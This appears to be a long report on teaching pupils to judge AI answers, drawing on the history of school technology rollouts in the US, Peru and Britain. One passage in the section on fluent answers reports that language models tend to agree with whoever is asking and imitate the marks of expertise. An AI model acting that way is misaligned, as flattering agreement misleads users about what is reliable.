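# Lessons from past school technology rollouts for teaching critical use of AI

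## What critical use of AI means and how school programmes are judged

Critical use of AI means judging whether an AI system's answer is good enough to rely on, checking it when it matters, and deciding when not to use AI at all. American schools have begun to teach it, and the European Commission wants European schools to do the same, usually as part of AI literacy. Schools were in a similar position when film, computers, the web and laptops arrived, and each time teachers who had qualified years earlier had to learn what to do with them. That history offers some evidence on how the new effort will go, but using it requires a clear idea of what pupils should learn and how to tell whether they have learned it.

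### Accepting and rejecting an AI answer

Suppose a pupil writing about the Chicago Race Riot of 1919 asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT what set it off. The correct answer is the murder of a Black teenager. If the chatbot blames a strike and the pupil copies that into the essay, this is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. If the chatbot gives the right cause but the pupil rejects it, having heard that chatbots make things up, this is under-reliance, which means rejecting an AI answer that is right. A pupil who uses AI critically might check the answer in a textbook before handing in the essay, but might not check it if they had asked only out of curiosity.

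Critical use sometimes means not using a chatbot. Singer reported in *The lesson of AI literacy class* in early 2026 that Scott Kern, a history teacher in Newark, New Jersey, had his class read and discuss newspaper clippings from 1919 before anyone put an argument about a riot to a chatbot he had built. He wanted pupils to do their first thinking without it.

Researchers who study AI advice use nearly the same vocabulary. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and describe over-reliance and under-reliance as above. They use "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Critical use is somewhat wider because it also covers deciding whether to ask AI at all. Over-reliance differs from trust because it is a behaviour rather than a feeling. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out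 in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. A pupil who distrusts chatbots can therefore still copy from one.

Anyone measuring reliance on AI has to count two errors separately, following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, because a change that reduces one can increase the other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each kind of input, with explanations. People with the fuller display made good decisions (following correct advice or overriding wrong advice) 66.9% of the time, against 61.8% for those with the plain one. This gain came mostly from agreeing with the AI more. People with the fuller display followed correct advice more often (77.4% against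 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), and the total rose because the AI was usually right. The more accurate the AI, the higher blind agreement scores on such a total, and the less well the total measures whether a person can spot a wrong answer.

### Why fluent answers are hard to judge

A chatbot may give a false cause for the 1919 riot in the same confident prose as the true one, whereas a person who is making something up often hesitates or contradicts himself. Ibrahim and colleagues list several features of language models, the systems behind chatbots, that hide errors. The models imitate the outward marks of expertise, such as citations and orderly structure, and tend to agree with whoever is asking, so users mistake polished answers for reliable ones.

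In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations also made people more confident in an AI's answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that included the words "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. But Ibrahim and colleagues wrote a year later that models tended to sound confident by default and could not reliably express uncertainty when they should.

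Experience alone may not help much either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to believe the assistant, so the always-right one persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. When they did not see it, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, so they were in effect unable to tell the two apart.

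These conditions made the task hard. The researchers chose questions on which students in an earlier test had scored 47%, about the same as guessing, and told participants not to look anything up. The result therefore describes what people do when they cannot check, and checking is a large part of critical use. It is still a fair picture of much everyday use, where no one supplies the correct answer afterwards.

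Knowledge of chatbots may make a difference. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong, while people with more chatbot literacy did better when the answer was wrong. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether schools could produce the same advantage by teaching chatbot literacy.

### What schools have started to teach

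Many American public schools first tried to ban chatbots. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order urging schools to teach AI literacy from kindergarten, and by the 2026 school year a growing number had turned to showing pupils what chatbots get wrong. *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a summer training session in Charleston, South Carolina, where an instructor asked an AI tool for a world map and got one with Mali spelled "Mail" and Egypt labelled "Sopth". She recommended the demonstration as a way to stop pupils trusting AI too much. By then 37 states had published guidance on AI for schools.

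The map is a quick lesson, but it has two weaknesses. Anyone who knows a country's name can see that it is misspelled, but other AI errors, such as an invented cause of a riot, are not obvious. A lesson made up only of blunders could also teach students to rely on AI too little. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, draw on earlier experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make even a single error became more likely to reject it. They argue that schools should aim for trust that matches what a system can do, rather than raising or lowering trust across the board, but they have not yet tested their own teaching method for this in classrooms. One Charleston teacher told Gecker and Bynum that he was looking for a balance that would not "scare students away from AI" or send them running to it.

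AI literacy is the much wider set of knowledge and skills about AI that schools now aim to teach, and officials divide it up in different ways. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* announced one framework in June 2026, written jointly with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It has 19 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. According to Rowe's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), deciding when not to use AI runs through the finished version. The US Department of Labor's version for workers has five areas, including evaluating AI outputs, according to THE Journal's *Department of Labor Report Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026). A pupil could therefore finish a good AI literacy course able to write clear prompts and explain how a model learns from data, but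 no better at catching a false answer about 1919.

### The chain from classroom to public

Several steps lie between the arrival of a technology and a more capable public. Teachers train to use the technology, their lessons change, pupils gain a skill, and the skill lasts and carries over to life outside school. A programme can succeed at one step and fail at the next. A district can put every teacher through a course on chatbots and find that lessons barely change. Or lessons can change and pupils can learn to find mistakes in a history worksheet, but two years later believe what a chatbot tells them about the dose of a medicine without checking it.

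IPEELL, a programme in England that taught pupils to plan, monitor and revise their writing, did well in a small trial but much less well in a larger one. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that pays for trials of teaching programmes, first tested it in 26 schools with pupils who struggled to write, and they made about nine months' more progress than similar pupils without it. The EEF then paid for a much larger trial. Yeomans explains in *Scaling education interventions* that the developers could no longer train every teacher themselves, so they trained trainers, who trained the teachers. According to the EEF's *IPEELL* page, those trainers had never seen the programme in a classroom, and their sessions had too few practical examples. After two years pupils were about two months ahead in writing, a gap small enough to be due to chance. After one year they were slightly behind.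 They also made less progress in reading, spelling and maths, possibly because writing took time away from those subjects.

Weaker training probably explains part of the drop, and a different group of pupils another part, since the larger trial included whole classes instead of only weak writers. Among pupils with low earlier results, the gain was about three months, still well short of nine. Trials of this kind rarely isolate the effect of one link.

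### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers usually judge school programmes with randomised trials, in which they assign pupils, classes or schools by lot either to the programme or to a comparison group that carries on as usual or gets something else. Random assignment matters because volunteers differ from everyone else. If the schools that sign up for an AI course have energetic heads and more money, their pupils may improve faster with or without the course. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Evaluation glossary* also warns of the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are being studied. One remedy is to give the comparison group a different programme.

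Studies use different tests, so researchers convert results into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores are spread. The formula is

effect size = (average of programme group − average of comparison group) ÷ SD

If a test has an SD of 15 points, and the comparison group averages 100 and the programme group 101.5, the effect is 1.5 ÷ 15, or 0.1 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a pupil from the middle of the group (the 50th percentile) to about the 54th percentile, ahead of about four more pupils in every hundred.

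That is tiny by the best-known yardstick, proposed by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in the 1960s, under which 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that those thresholds mislead in education, where an effect Cohen would call small is larger than the effects of most programmes researchers have tested. Across 747 randomised trials with standardised tests, the median effect was 0.10 SD, and he suggests treating 0.20 SD or more as large and anything under 0.05 as small. From about the age of eleven, a year of growing up and going to school adds 0.40 SD or less. In Kraft (2023), *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, 36% of effects fell below 0.05 SD, and including unpublished failures would raise that figure. Nearly all these tests were in maths and English, so the benchmarks apply only loosely to a test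 of judging AI answers.

The circumstances of a trial can affect its results as much as the programme does. Charities and governments often fund an efficacy trial first and then an effectiveness trial. An efficacy trial tests a programme on a small scale under good conditions, with its developers closely involved. An effectiveness trial tests it under ordinary conditions and at scale, which for the EEF usually means 100 schools or more. *Scale-up of EEF efficacy trials to effectiveness trials* (Maxwell, Stiell and colleagues, 2021) compares the results for seven programmes that went through both, including IPEELL. The table shows its finding beside three of Kraft's comparisons.

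| Comparison | Larger effect (SD) | Smaller effect (SD) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven programmes: efficacy trials v. effectiveness trials (means) | 0.25 | 0.01 | Maxwell and colleagues |
| Trials with up to 100 pupils v. more than 2,000 (medians) | 0.24 | 0.03 | Kraft (2020) |
| Narrow tests v. broad tests (medians) | 0.17 | 0.10 | Kraft (2020) |
| Coaching: effect on teaching v. on pupils' achievement | 0.47 | 0.18 | Kraft (2020) |

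Coaching here means repeatedly observing teachers' own lessons and giving them feedback. Its row illustrates the chain, since the effect on what teachers do is more than twice the effect on what their pupils learn. Maxwell and colleagues note that several of the larger trials in the top row differed from the smaller ones in design or in the age of the pupils, which accounts for part of the fall. Some developers also took "real-world conditions" to mean that they should stop checking how well schools were delivering the programme.

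American evidence points the same way. Kraft reports that the US Department of Education picked 67 programmes for expansion because of earlier good results, but only 12 produced clear gains at scale. Tutoring has held up better than most, yet *What impacts should we expect from tutoring at scale?*, by Kraft, Schueler and Falken, found that its effects in the trials closest to real large programmes were only a third to a half of its overall effect. Education Week (2025) reported that schools often cannot provide the three or more sessions a week, in very small groups, that the research suggests. Kraft argues that programmes are generally harder to spread the more they require people to change their behaviour, which makes new ways of teaching harder to spread than air conditioning.

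Asking teachers whether their lessons have changed, or pupils whether they check what a chatbot tells them, is the easiest way to judge a programme, but it measures attitudes and memory at best. Raees and Papangelis argue that the trust people report does not show whether they rely on AI appropriately, and in *The Decision to Verify* people who rated their own familiarity higher did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Watching a lesson, or giving pupils a false answer and seeing how they respond, takes more work but reveals more. Kraft adds that tests researchers write to match their own programme often show effects two to four times as large as those on broad state tests, and that effects usually shrink over time. A demanding test of an AI course would therefore take place long after the last lesson, on a subject the course did not cover, and would mix right and wrong answers so that pupils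 could fail by believing too much or too little.

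## How long schools have taken to absorb a new technology

Thomas Edison, who wanted schools to teach with motion pictures, predicted in 1913 that books would soon be obsolete in public schools and that the school system would change completely within ten years. *On technology in schools, think evolution, not revolution*, an MIT News profile of Justin Reich, who studies school technology at MIT, opens with this forecast. In 1922, Edison was still predicting that films would largely replace textbooks within a few years, but pupils still read textbooks today.

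*Teachers and Machines* (1986), by the Stanford University education historian Larry Cuban, traces the use of film, radio and television in American classrooms. Promoters made promises like Edison's for each technology, but most teachers used it only occasionally. The obstacles to film were practical. Projectors and films cost money, the equipment was often elsewhere when a teacher wanted it, many teachers did not know how to run it, and finding a film that suited the week's lesson took time.

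A school can get past one obstacle to using a new technology and stop at the next, so a single figure for how long schools take to absorb it leaves out a lot. It is more useful to measure four delays separately, each from the time the technology becomes available: how long until schools have it, teachers have had training in it, lessons change, and researchers know what works. AI reached schools almost at once, and training has followed faster than it did for the web. Lessons have changed much less, and good evidence on what works is still scarce.

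### Getting the technology into schools

The National Center for Education Statistics, the statistical office of the US Department of Education, found that 35% of public schools had an internet connection in 1994 and 99% had one in 2001. But a school could count as connected if it had one online computer in the library. The share of classrooms with a connection was 3% in 1994, 51% in 1998 and 87% in 2001, so a typical classroom was connected about four years after 1994, and some were still unconnected after seven.

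Peru took longer. In the early 2000s its government launched Plan Huascarán, a programme meant to bring computers and the internet to 32,000 schools by 2020. A school could join only if it had electricity and a computer room secured against theft. Between 2007 and 2020, more than 11,300 of roughly 31,000 public primary schools went online.

Most American schools could adopt AI without new wiring because they already had computers and internet connections. BFI's *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026), a brief from an economics institute at the University of Chicago, summarises a survey of more than 1,200 school principals by the economists Campos and Singleton. Teachers were using generative AI in 6% of schools in 2022 and in 90% by 2025. Schools took up AI faster than they took up the web, although a school may count towards the 90% even if only a few of its teachers use AI.

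Surveys of teachers give lower numbers. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, found that 18% of teachers were using AI for teaching in autumn 2023 and another 15% had tried it. The research arm of the newspaper Education Week, which counts even "a little" use, found a similar total that year, 34%. Its figure fell to 32% in 2024 and rose to 61% in 2025, according to Langreo's *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (2026). Other estimates vary with the question and the sample. *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (eSchool News, 2026) reports that RAND found 53% of core-subject teachers using AI in 2025. *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (GovTech, 2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group,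 found 85% of teachers using it in the 2024–25 school year.

Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reported in November that, after earlier growth, educators' use of AI had held steady over the past year. A month earlier, Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reported a Gallup figure of 59%, close to Education Week's 61% the year before. Some nonusers may never start, since 21% of teachers in the 2025 survey had never used AI and did not plan to.

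### Training the teachers

By 1999 nearly all American schools and 63% of their classrooms had internet access. But in a National Center for Education Statistics survey that year, only about a third of teachers felt well or very well prepared to use computers and the internet in their lessons. In Peru, teacher training was officially part of Plan Huascarán but got little attention in practice.

Training on AI started sooner. Education Week's surveys have followed the share of teachers who have had any of it, and more recently how much they have had. The figures below come from Langreo (2025), in *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast*, from her later article on why more teachers use AI, and from Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*

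| Survey | Any AI training | Several sessions | Ongoing training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13% | – | – |
| January–March 2024 | 29% | – | – |
| October 2024 | 42% | – | – |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | 14% | 5% |
| Early 2026 | 58% | 22% | 9% |

Broken down, the last row shows that 27% of teachers had attended only one training session and 42% had attended none. Fewer than one in ten were getting ongoing training. The early 2026 survey of 651 teachers has a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the trend is clear. In November, *Teachers Pinpoint What's Missing in Professional Development About AI* (Langreo, 2026) confirmed that most educators had now had some training, though the content of the sessions is a separate problem.

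School districts, the local bodies that run American public schools, also took their first steps quickly. RAND found that the share of districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later. Based on districts' plans, RAND expected about three-quarters to have done so by autumn 2025, according to MeriTalk SLG's *Half of US School Districts Trained on AI in 2024*.

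Districts have fallen short of plans like these before. *More districts eye AI training for teachers* (eSchool News, 2025) reports that in autumn 2023 another 37% of districts intended to train teachers before the school year ended, which would have brought the total to 60%. RAND later found 48% in a new sample, so only about two-thirds of the planned growth had happened, and several months late. If districts fell short of the later plans by the same proportion, about 66% would have trained teachers by autumn 2025. BFI found that 64% of schools had offered any AI training by 2025. Schools and districts are different units, so the match is partly luck, but both figures suggest that the projected three-quarters was too hopeful.

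Poorer districts are further behind in training teachers on AI. In autumn 2024, 67% of districts with few poor pupils had trained teachers, against 39% of those with many. RAND projected, according to Education Week, that by the following autumn nearly all the better-off districts would have done so, but only six in ten of the poorest. Even if every district carried out its plans, the poorest would still be below the better-off districts' 2024 level in 2025, which puts them more than a year behind on training for a technology that is only a few years old.

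BFI found that schools in larger districts had done more to build AI into their policies, training and guidance. Allowing for district size closed over a third of the gap between disadvantaged schools and others, more than allowing for spending per pupil did. Schools with more enthusiastic principals had also done more, but principals' enthusiasm explained almost none of the gap. District size plausibly matters because a large district can employ someone to organise training, while in a small one the task falls to whichever staff have time.

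The last teachers to be trained in AI may also take the longest to reach. K-12 Dive reported that nearly all the district leaders in RAND's survey said their AI training was optional. When Education Week asked teachers early in 2026 how eager they were to learn about using AI in their teaching, 13% said "not at all" and 24% "slightly". Optional sessions reach willing people first, so raising the share of trained teachers above 58% is likely to be harder than reaching 58% was.

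### When lessons change

Reich argues in *Three Lessons from the History of Education Technology* (2014) that training mostly doesn't change what happens in class at first. Teachers who get a new technology use it to do what they were already doing. His example is the Apple Classrooms of Tomorrow, a project that began in the mid-1980s and gave a small number of classrooms plenty of computers. Judith Sandholtz, one of the researchers who followed the teachers, described five stages they went through.

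In the first stage, entry, teachers struggled with the machines themselves. At adoption, they used computers to support the lessons they already taught, such as drill. At adaptation, the lessons were still familiar but pupils got through more work. At appropriation, teachers were at ease with the technology and used it where it helped. At invention, they built new kinds of lessons around it, such as projects that crossed several subjects. The model gives the order of the stages but not how long each one takes, and it came from classrooms with far more equipment and support than ordinary schools had.

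Most use of AI by teachers fits the earlier stages. According to BFI, educators use it mainly for planning lessons and administrative work, and 88% of principals say it rarely or never replaces classroom instruction. Anthony Salutari, the principal of a Connecticut high school, told Heubeck that his team began with planning, scheduling and emails to parents, and had found it harder to move on to teaching and learning. Critical use comes much later on Sandholtz's scale. For example, a lesson in which pupils test a chatbot's account of a riot against newspapers of the time comes near the end because it is a new kind of lesson.

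Reich told MIT News that he suspects teachers are giving more class time to writing, so that pupils can't hand in a chatbot's essay as their own. This change keeps AI out of the work and gives pupils no practice in judging what it tells them.

The best evidence on how many years schools take comes from Peru. In *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning*, Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023) used national test scores from more than two million second graders, who are about seven, to measure the effect of connecting a school to the internet. In the first year after connection, scores were about 0.03 SD higher in maths and 0.02 in reading than they would otherwise have been. After five years the gains were about 0.11 and 0.06. Each year's test covered a new group of seven-year-olds, so the gains grew because the schools had become better at using the connection, not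 because the same children had spent longer online.

The economists compared children in the same school before and after it went online, using the fact that schools connected in different years. Connections were not randomly assigned, but schools about to get one were not already pulling ahead, which suggests that officials had not favored improving schools. The results also held up when the economists allowed for changes in textbooks, buildings and computers.

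In a 2021 draft of the study, Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone showed that schools gradually hired teachers with formal training in computing after getting internet access. By the fifth year, a school was 30% more likely to have such a teacher than before it went online. Scores rose as the new staff arrived, which suggests that schools needed these teachers as well as the connection, although something else could have caused both trends. Children's reported internet use also rose by half over the same period.

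More time does not guarantee better results, as another Peruvian programme shows. In 2009 the government began giving a laptop to every pupil in a group of poor rural schools under its One Laptop per Child programme. Officials had chosen the schools by lot, which makes the comparison stronger than the one for the internet. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), in *Laptops in the Long-Run*, followed 296 schools that got the laptops and 235 that did not. Through 2016 the laptop schools did no better on the same national test, and the effects did not grow over time. The researchers could rule out gains larger than 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading.

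After four years, pupils in the laptop schools were much better at operating the laptops (by 0.40 SD) but no better at using the internet, which the laptops could not access. Their teachers had received brief training but were no more skilled with digital tools than other teachers, and used computers in class only slightly more.

The two programmes differed in too many ways for anyone to say exactly why one improved with time. The laptop schools were poorer, more remote and mostly offline. But the comparison does qualify the five-year figure. In the schools that improved, the staff changed as well as the equipment. Where teachers' skills did not change, there was no improvement after seven years.

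### Waiting for evidence

Measuring a five-year effect takes at least five years, and researchers then need time to obtain the data, analyse it and publish. Plan Huascarán dates from the early 2000s, and the main study of its effects on learning came out in 2023. The laptop programme reached schools in 2009. An evaluation of its first 15 months appeared in a journal in 2017, and the long-run results followed in 2024. Correcting the way people were taught to judge websites took about 25 years.

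Early results can mislead. Lakdawala and colleagues note that the short-run estimates alone would have led to different conclusions about the internet. Most trials of school computers run for about a year, and many are small. The 2021 draft lists several with between 13 and 318 schools, whose estimated gains of 0.05 to 0.11 SD were too uncertain to tell apart from zero. For laptops, the early result held, with no gain after 15 months or after seven years. An official reading either programme's first results could not have known whether they would last.

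AI poses a difficulty that wiring did not, because it changes so quickly. A school internet connection installed in 2007 did roughly the same job in 2012, but the chatbots that pupils use change every few months. If a district began a five-year programme in 2025, its results would arrive after 2030 and would describe lessons designed around systems that had long been out of use. General habits, such as checking a claim elsewhere, should stay useful longer than a lesson about the mistakes of a particular chatbot.

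Meanwhile principals are guessing. When BFI's survey asked whether AI had improved pupils' learning, 25% believed it had and 30% said it had not.

### An arrival technology

Reich calls AI an "arrival technology" because pupils had chatbots on their phones and home computers before schools had decided whether to allow them. Schools adopt most technology before pupils encounter it, with officials choosing a product, buying it, installing it and training people to use it. With AI, those steps came later or not at all.

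BFI describes the spread of AI as decentralised and bottom-up, with pupils using it mainly for homework help and drafting essays. Most principals reported having no written policy on it. RAND found that 54% of students were using AI by 2025, about the same share as core-subject teachers, so teachers had no head start. By contrast, the slow wiring of classrooms in the 1990s gave schools some time to prepare, though many did not use it well.

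Some AI, however, came into schools inside products they already had. Canva, Google and Microsoft have built it into their tools, and Waymond Jackson, the president of a non-profit that trains teachers in technology, told Langreo that teachers no longer have to go looking for it. Districts have some say over software they pay for, but very little over a pupil's phone.

Teachers' use of AI has not closely followed their training in it, judging roughly from Education Week's figures. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of teachers with some training rose from 13% to 42%, but use did not rise. The next year, training grew by only eight points and use nearly doubled. Training then kept growing while use levelled off. Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD, which provides training for teachers, credited training with helping to increase use, and it may work with a lag. National averages also can't show whether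 the teachers who attended sessions were the ones who started using AI. Still, the pattern looks more like AI spreading on its own than schools introducing it.

Access to new technology has not made schools equal. Reich told MIT News that almost every educational technology has benefited the affluent more, even when it was free, because people with more money, knowledge and connections are better placed to take advantage. Pupils in poor schools can use the same AI chatbots as pupils in rich ones, but their schools lag in both teacher training and guidance. RAND found that 13% of principals in the poorest schools said their school or district had provided any guidance on AI, compared with 25% in the least poor ones.

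The main problem with teaching critical use late is that pupils form their habits before anyone teaches them better ones. Pupils who started American high school in autumn 2022, a few months before ChatGPT became widely known, graduated in early summer 2026. In their last winter at school, 42% of teachers had received no training on AI. There is little reason to think that using AI during those years taught pupils to judge its answers, because people in Jones and colleagues' experiment learned whether to believe an AI assistant only when someone showed them the correct answers.

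### Whether faster training shortens the delay

Schools' record on equipment and training looks better for AI than for the web. The table starts in 1994 for the web in American schools and in late 2022 for AI, and uses data from Peru where American data are missing.

| Delay | Earlier technologies | AI in American schools |
|---|---|---|
| Until schools have it | About 4 years for half of classrooms to go online | Under 3 years for 90% of schools to have teachers using it |
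| Until teachers have training | After 5 years, a third felt well prepared | About 3 years for half to have had any session |
| Until lessons change | In Peru, schools still improving 5 years after going online | Little change after 3 years |
| Until there is sound evidence | About 15 years for laptops in Peru, 20 for the internet | No long-run results yet |

The training row makes AI training look further along than it is, because it compares the share of teachers who felt prepared in 1999 with the share who have attended any AI training. Many of the teachers who felt unprepared in 1999 had presumably attended a workshop or two. A better match for AI would be the share of teachers who have had several sessions or ongoing training, which was 31% in early 2026. By that measure, AI after a little over three years is about where the web was after five. That lead of perhaps two years is a generous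 estimate, since teachers can attend several sessions and still feel unprepared.

Those two years may not fully carry through to pupils, because lessons depend on more than teachers having had some training. In Peru, the slow part came afterwards, as schools brought in staff with the right skills and worked out what to do with the connection. Reich makes the same point about technology in general in The Conversation, quoted by MIT News: "It takes years for educators to develop new practices and norms". Holding a single workshop in 2024 instead of 2027 does not shorten that stage much unless something follows it.

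Pat Yongpradit of Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science teaching, takes a more relaxed view. He told Langreo that AI in education is like a marathon in which the best-trained teachers have reached only the two-mile mark, so someone who has not started is only two miles behind. He is right that teachers who start late can catch up, and they may even skip some lessons about chatbots that no longer exist. But pupils are not waiting for their teachers to catch up before using AI.

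The larger gains would come around 2028 if American schools started learning to teach with AI in 2023, when teachers first got training in any number, and learned as quickly as Peruvian schools learned to use the internet. Few teachers had any training in 2023, so most schools started later. According to RAND's figures, the poorest districts started at least a year after that.

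## National rollouts that gave teachers short training

In 1999 the British government set out to train every serving teacher to use computers in lessons. It paid for short courses, which teachers mostly took in their own time, and about four-fifths of them finished. Inspectors in England concluded that the training had substantially achieved its aims in only a third of schools. Ten years later Peru's government gave out laptops in rural schools and planned a week's training for the teachers there, but the laptops made little difference to the teachers' lessons.

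### Britain's course for every teacher

The £230 million came from the National Lottery through a public body, the New Opportunities Fund, and teachers called the scheme NOF. It covered information and communications technology (ICT), the British school term for computers, software and the internet. In *Don't pass up on ICT training*, Ross described the scheme as probably the biggest staff development scheme in British educational history.

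The training was meant to teach more than computer skills. The government wanted serving teachers to reach the standard it now expected of newly qualified ones, according to *I>C>T Into the Classroom of Tomorrow* (2002), a report by HMIE, Scotland's school inspectorate. In England, teachers were supposed to learn to decide "when, when not and how" to use ICT in their subjects, according to *ICT in schools* (2004), a report by Ofsted, the English inspectorate. For example, a maths teacher would learn to judge whether a spreadsheet would help a class understand averages or just use up the lesson. Critical use of AI includes deciding when not to use it, which takes similar judgement.

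*Learning from NOF*, an article in the British teachers' newspaper Tes, describes some choices the planners made that were new at the time. They invited companies to provide training alongside universities and local authorities, and 47 approved providers took part. They wanted much of the learning to happen online, and they decided that the courses would cover classroom uses of ICT but not basic computer skills. Each school had about £450 per teacher, which it could spend only on training from an approved provider.

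Teachers were slow to sign up. After the first term, 45,000 of an estimated 450,000 had registered, according to Levis in Tes. Johnston (2001) reported in *£230m Lottery scheme attacked* that by spring 2001 only about half had enrolled and few had finished. The Fund then publicised the scheme better, and numbers rose as the March 2002 deadline for joining approached. About 96% of eligible teachers in England eventually signed up, and 80% of all teachers across the UK completed the training.

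### Why many teachers could not follow it

Schools were supposed to begin with a CD-ROM that assessed each teacher's needs. *High hopes for hi-tech* (Johnston, 1999) reported complaints that people had to know something about computers to use the CD-ROM. Most providers then taught at a distance, through printed materials, CD-ROMs and websites, with few face-to-face sessions, so teachers who were uneasy with computers had to learn about them largely by using one.

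Many participants also did not know enough about computers to follow the training's suggestions for classroom use, according to Tes. It was reporting a 2002 and 2003 evaluation of the scheme by MirandaNet, a network of educators interested in technology. For example, if a course suggested that a geography class put weather readings into a database and look for patterns, a teacher who could not make a database could not try the idea or judge whether it worked better than a paper chart.

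In 1999 the Teacher Training Agency, the government body that checked the quality of the courses in England, conceded that many teachers would need help with basic computer skills, but it wanted providers to give that help as part of the subject training. Policymakers later had to allow separate training in the basics. Tes' *What did we get for our training money?* describes the amount of basic training as massive, which is what the agency had wanted to avoid. Teachers who were learning to save files and search the web had less time to think about their lessons, and Ofsted concluded in 2004 that the need for technical competence had driven the training.

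The training also served teachers who were already expert poorly. Ofsted reported that some "sailed through with no challenge". Few courses had versions for different levels, and a provider training thousands of teachers had little chance of finding out what each one could do.

Even teachers who understood the material often had nowhere to try it. In 2001 English schools had one computer for every 13 primary pupils and one for every 8 secondary pupils, according to Ofsted's *ICT in Schools* (2002). Secondary schools kept many of their computers in rooms that ICT lessons filled for much of the week, so a history teacher might struggle to book one. Ofsted found that having their own computer, especially at home, was among the strongest influences on whether teachers' training succeeded. This is less of a problem for AI training, because most teachers can open a chatbot on a device they already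 have.

The other problem was finding time to train. When a British teacher leaves a class to attend training, the school usually has to pay a substitute, known as supply cover. The Fund's rules did not allow schools to spend its money on supply cover, so most teachers had to train after school or at home. In its first report, in 2001, Ofsted blamed this for slow progress. The next year it reported that teachers left alone with a CD-ROM often made little progress and gave up, and that in many secondary schools the programme had "simply ground to a halt".

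Alan Ogg, the inspector in charge of quality in Scotland, told Ross that cover was less of an issue than it had been in 1999. Schools were using their staff training days, and teachers were covering for one another. These arrangements got some people through the course, but teachers who took a colleague's class lost time for marking or preparation, and training days spent on computers could not be used for anything else.

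### What teachers said and what inspectors found

For its 2002 report, Ofsted visited 113 primary schools, 239 secondary school departments and 16 special schools. In about six in ten secondary schools and half of primaries, it judged that the training had so far "failed to tackle adequately" the quality of ICT use in classrooms. Ofsted also said that teachers' basic skills were better and that classes were using computers more, especially in primary schools.

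The figures rose only slightly after 2001, although some teachers had barely begun their courses when the inspectors visited that year. By 2004 Ofsted had visited several hundred more schools and departments and found that the training had met its aims significantly in about a third of schools and not at all in another third.

MirandaNet's results look much better. It surveyed a cross-section of 1,000 teachers, and three-quarters of the responses indicated successful learning. Some teachers said taking part had been essential to their development. About a fifth of the responses were critical, and these teachers wanted more on managing a class with computers, more lesson ideas and more time with colleagues.

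| What was counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers who finished the training, UK | 80% | Tes |
| Survey responses indicating successful learning | About 75% | Tes |
| Schools where the training met its aims significantly, England | About 33% | Ofsted |
| Schools where it did not meet them at all, England | About 33% | Ofsted |

The survey and the later inspections overlapped, so timing can't explain the difference. Different standards may explain some of it, because inspectors tend to be harder to please than people describing their own progress. But MirandaNet and Ofsted also asked about different things. A teacher who had learned to write worksheets on a computer could truthfully report learning something useful, even if an inspector correctly found that the teacher was no better at judging when a computer would improve a history lesson.

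Barton (2005), in *The impact of the new opportunities fund (NOF)*, a doctoral thesis on 17 primary schools, used questionnaires, interviews and diaries in which teachers recorded their use of ICT. She found that teachers' confidence had risen overall, but many still used computers in class infrequently, and often only for word processing and the internet. Her evidence came from teachers' own reports, like MirandaNet's, so researchers can learn from self-reports that lessons have not changed if they ask teachers what they did in class as well as whether they learned anything.

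Completion was an even weaker guide to whether teaching had changed. Kenny's *'Face to face' is key* reports that the Teacher Training Agency wanted 75% of those who had signed up to finish. Some of the teachers who did finish told Ofsted that doing the set tasks had made no difference to their teaching. The share of American teachers who have had any AI training, 58% in early 2026, also measures attendance, and the British record suggests that the share whose lessons have changed is much smaller.

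The schools that had chosen the providers were less satisfied than the teachers in the survey. Ofsted reported separately that primary schools, overall, did not find the training good value for money.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

In *A Failure of Delivery* (2004), Tom Conlon of Edinburgh University reviewed the official evaluations and blamed the training's failure on several faults, including equipment that was not ready, a failure to motivate teachers and too little attention to their working conditions. He also thought the planners had badly underestimated how much teachers needed to learn. According to his figures in Tes' *Bid to boost ICT a 'shocking failure'* (2004), a typical course lasted about 15 hours and had 46 target outcomes, which left roughly 20 minutes for each. Conlon cited a study that said teachers need at least 80 hours before they can really begin to build technology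 into their lessons.

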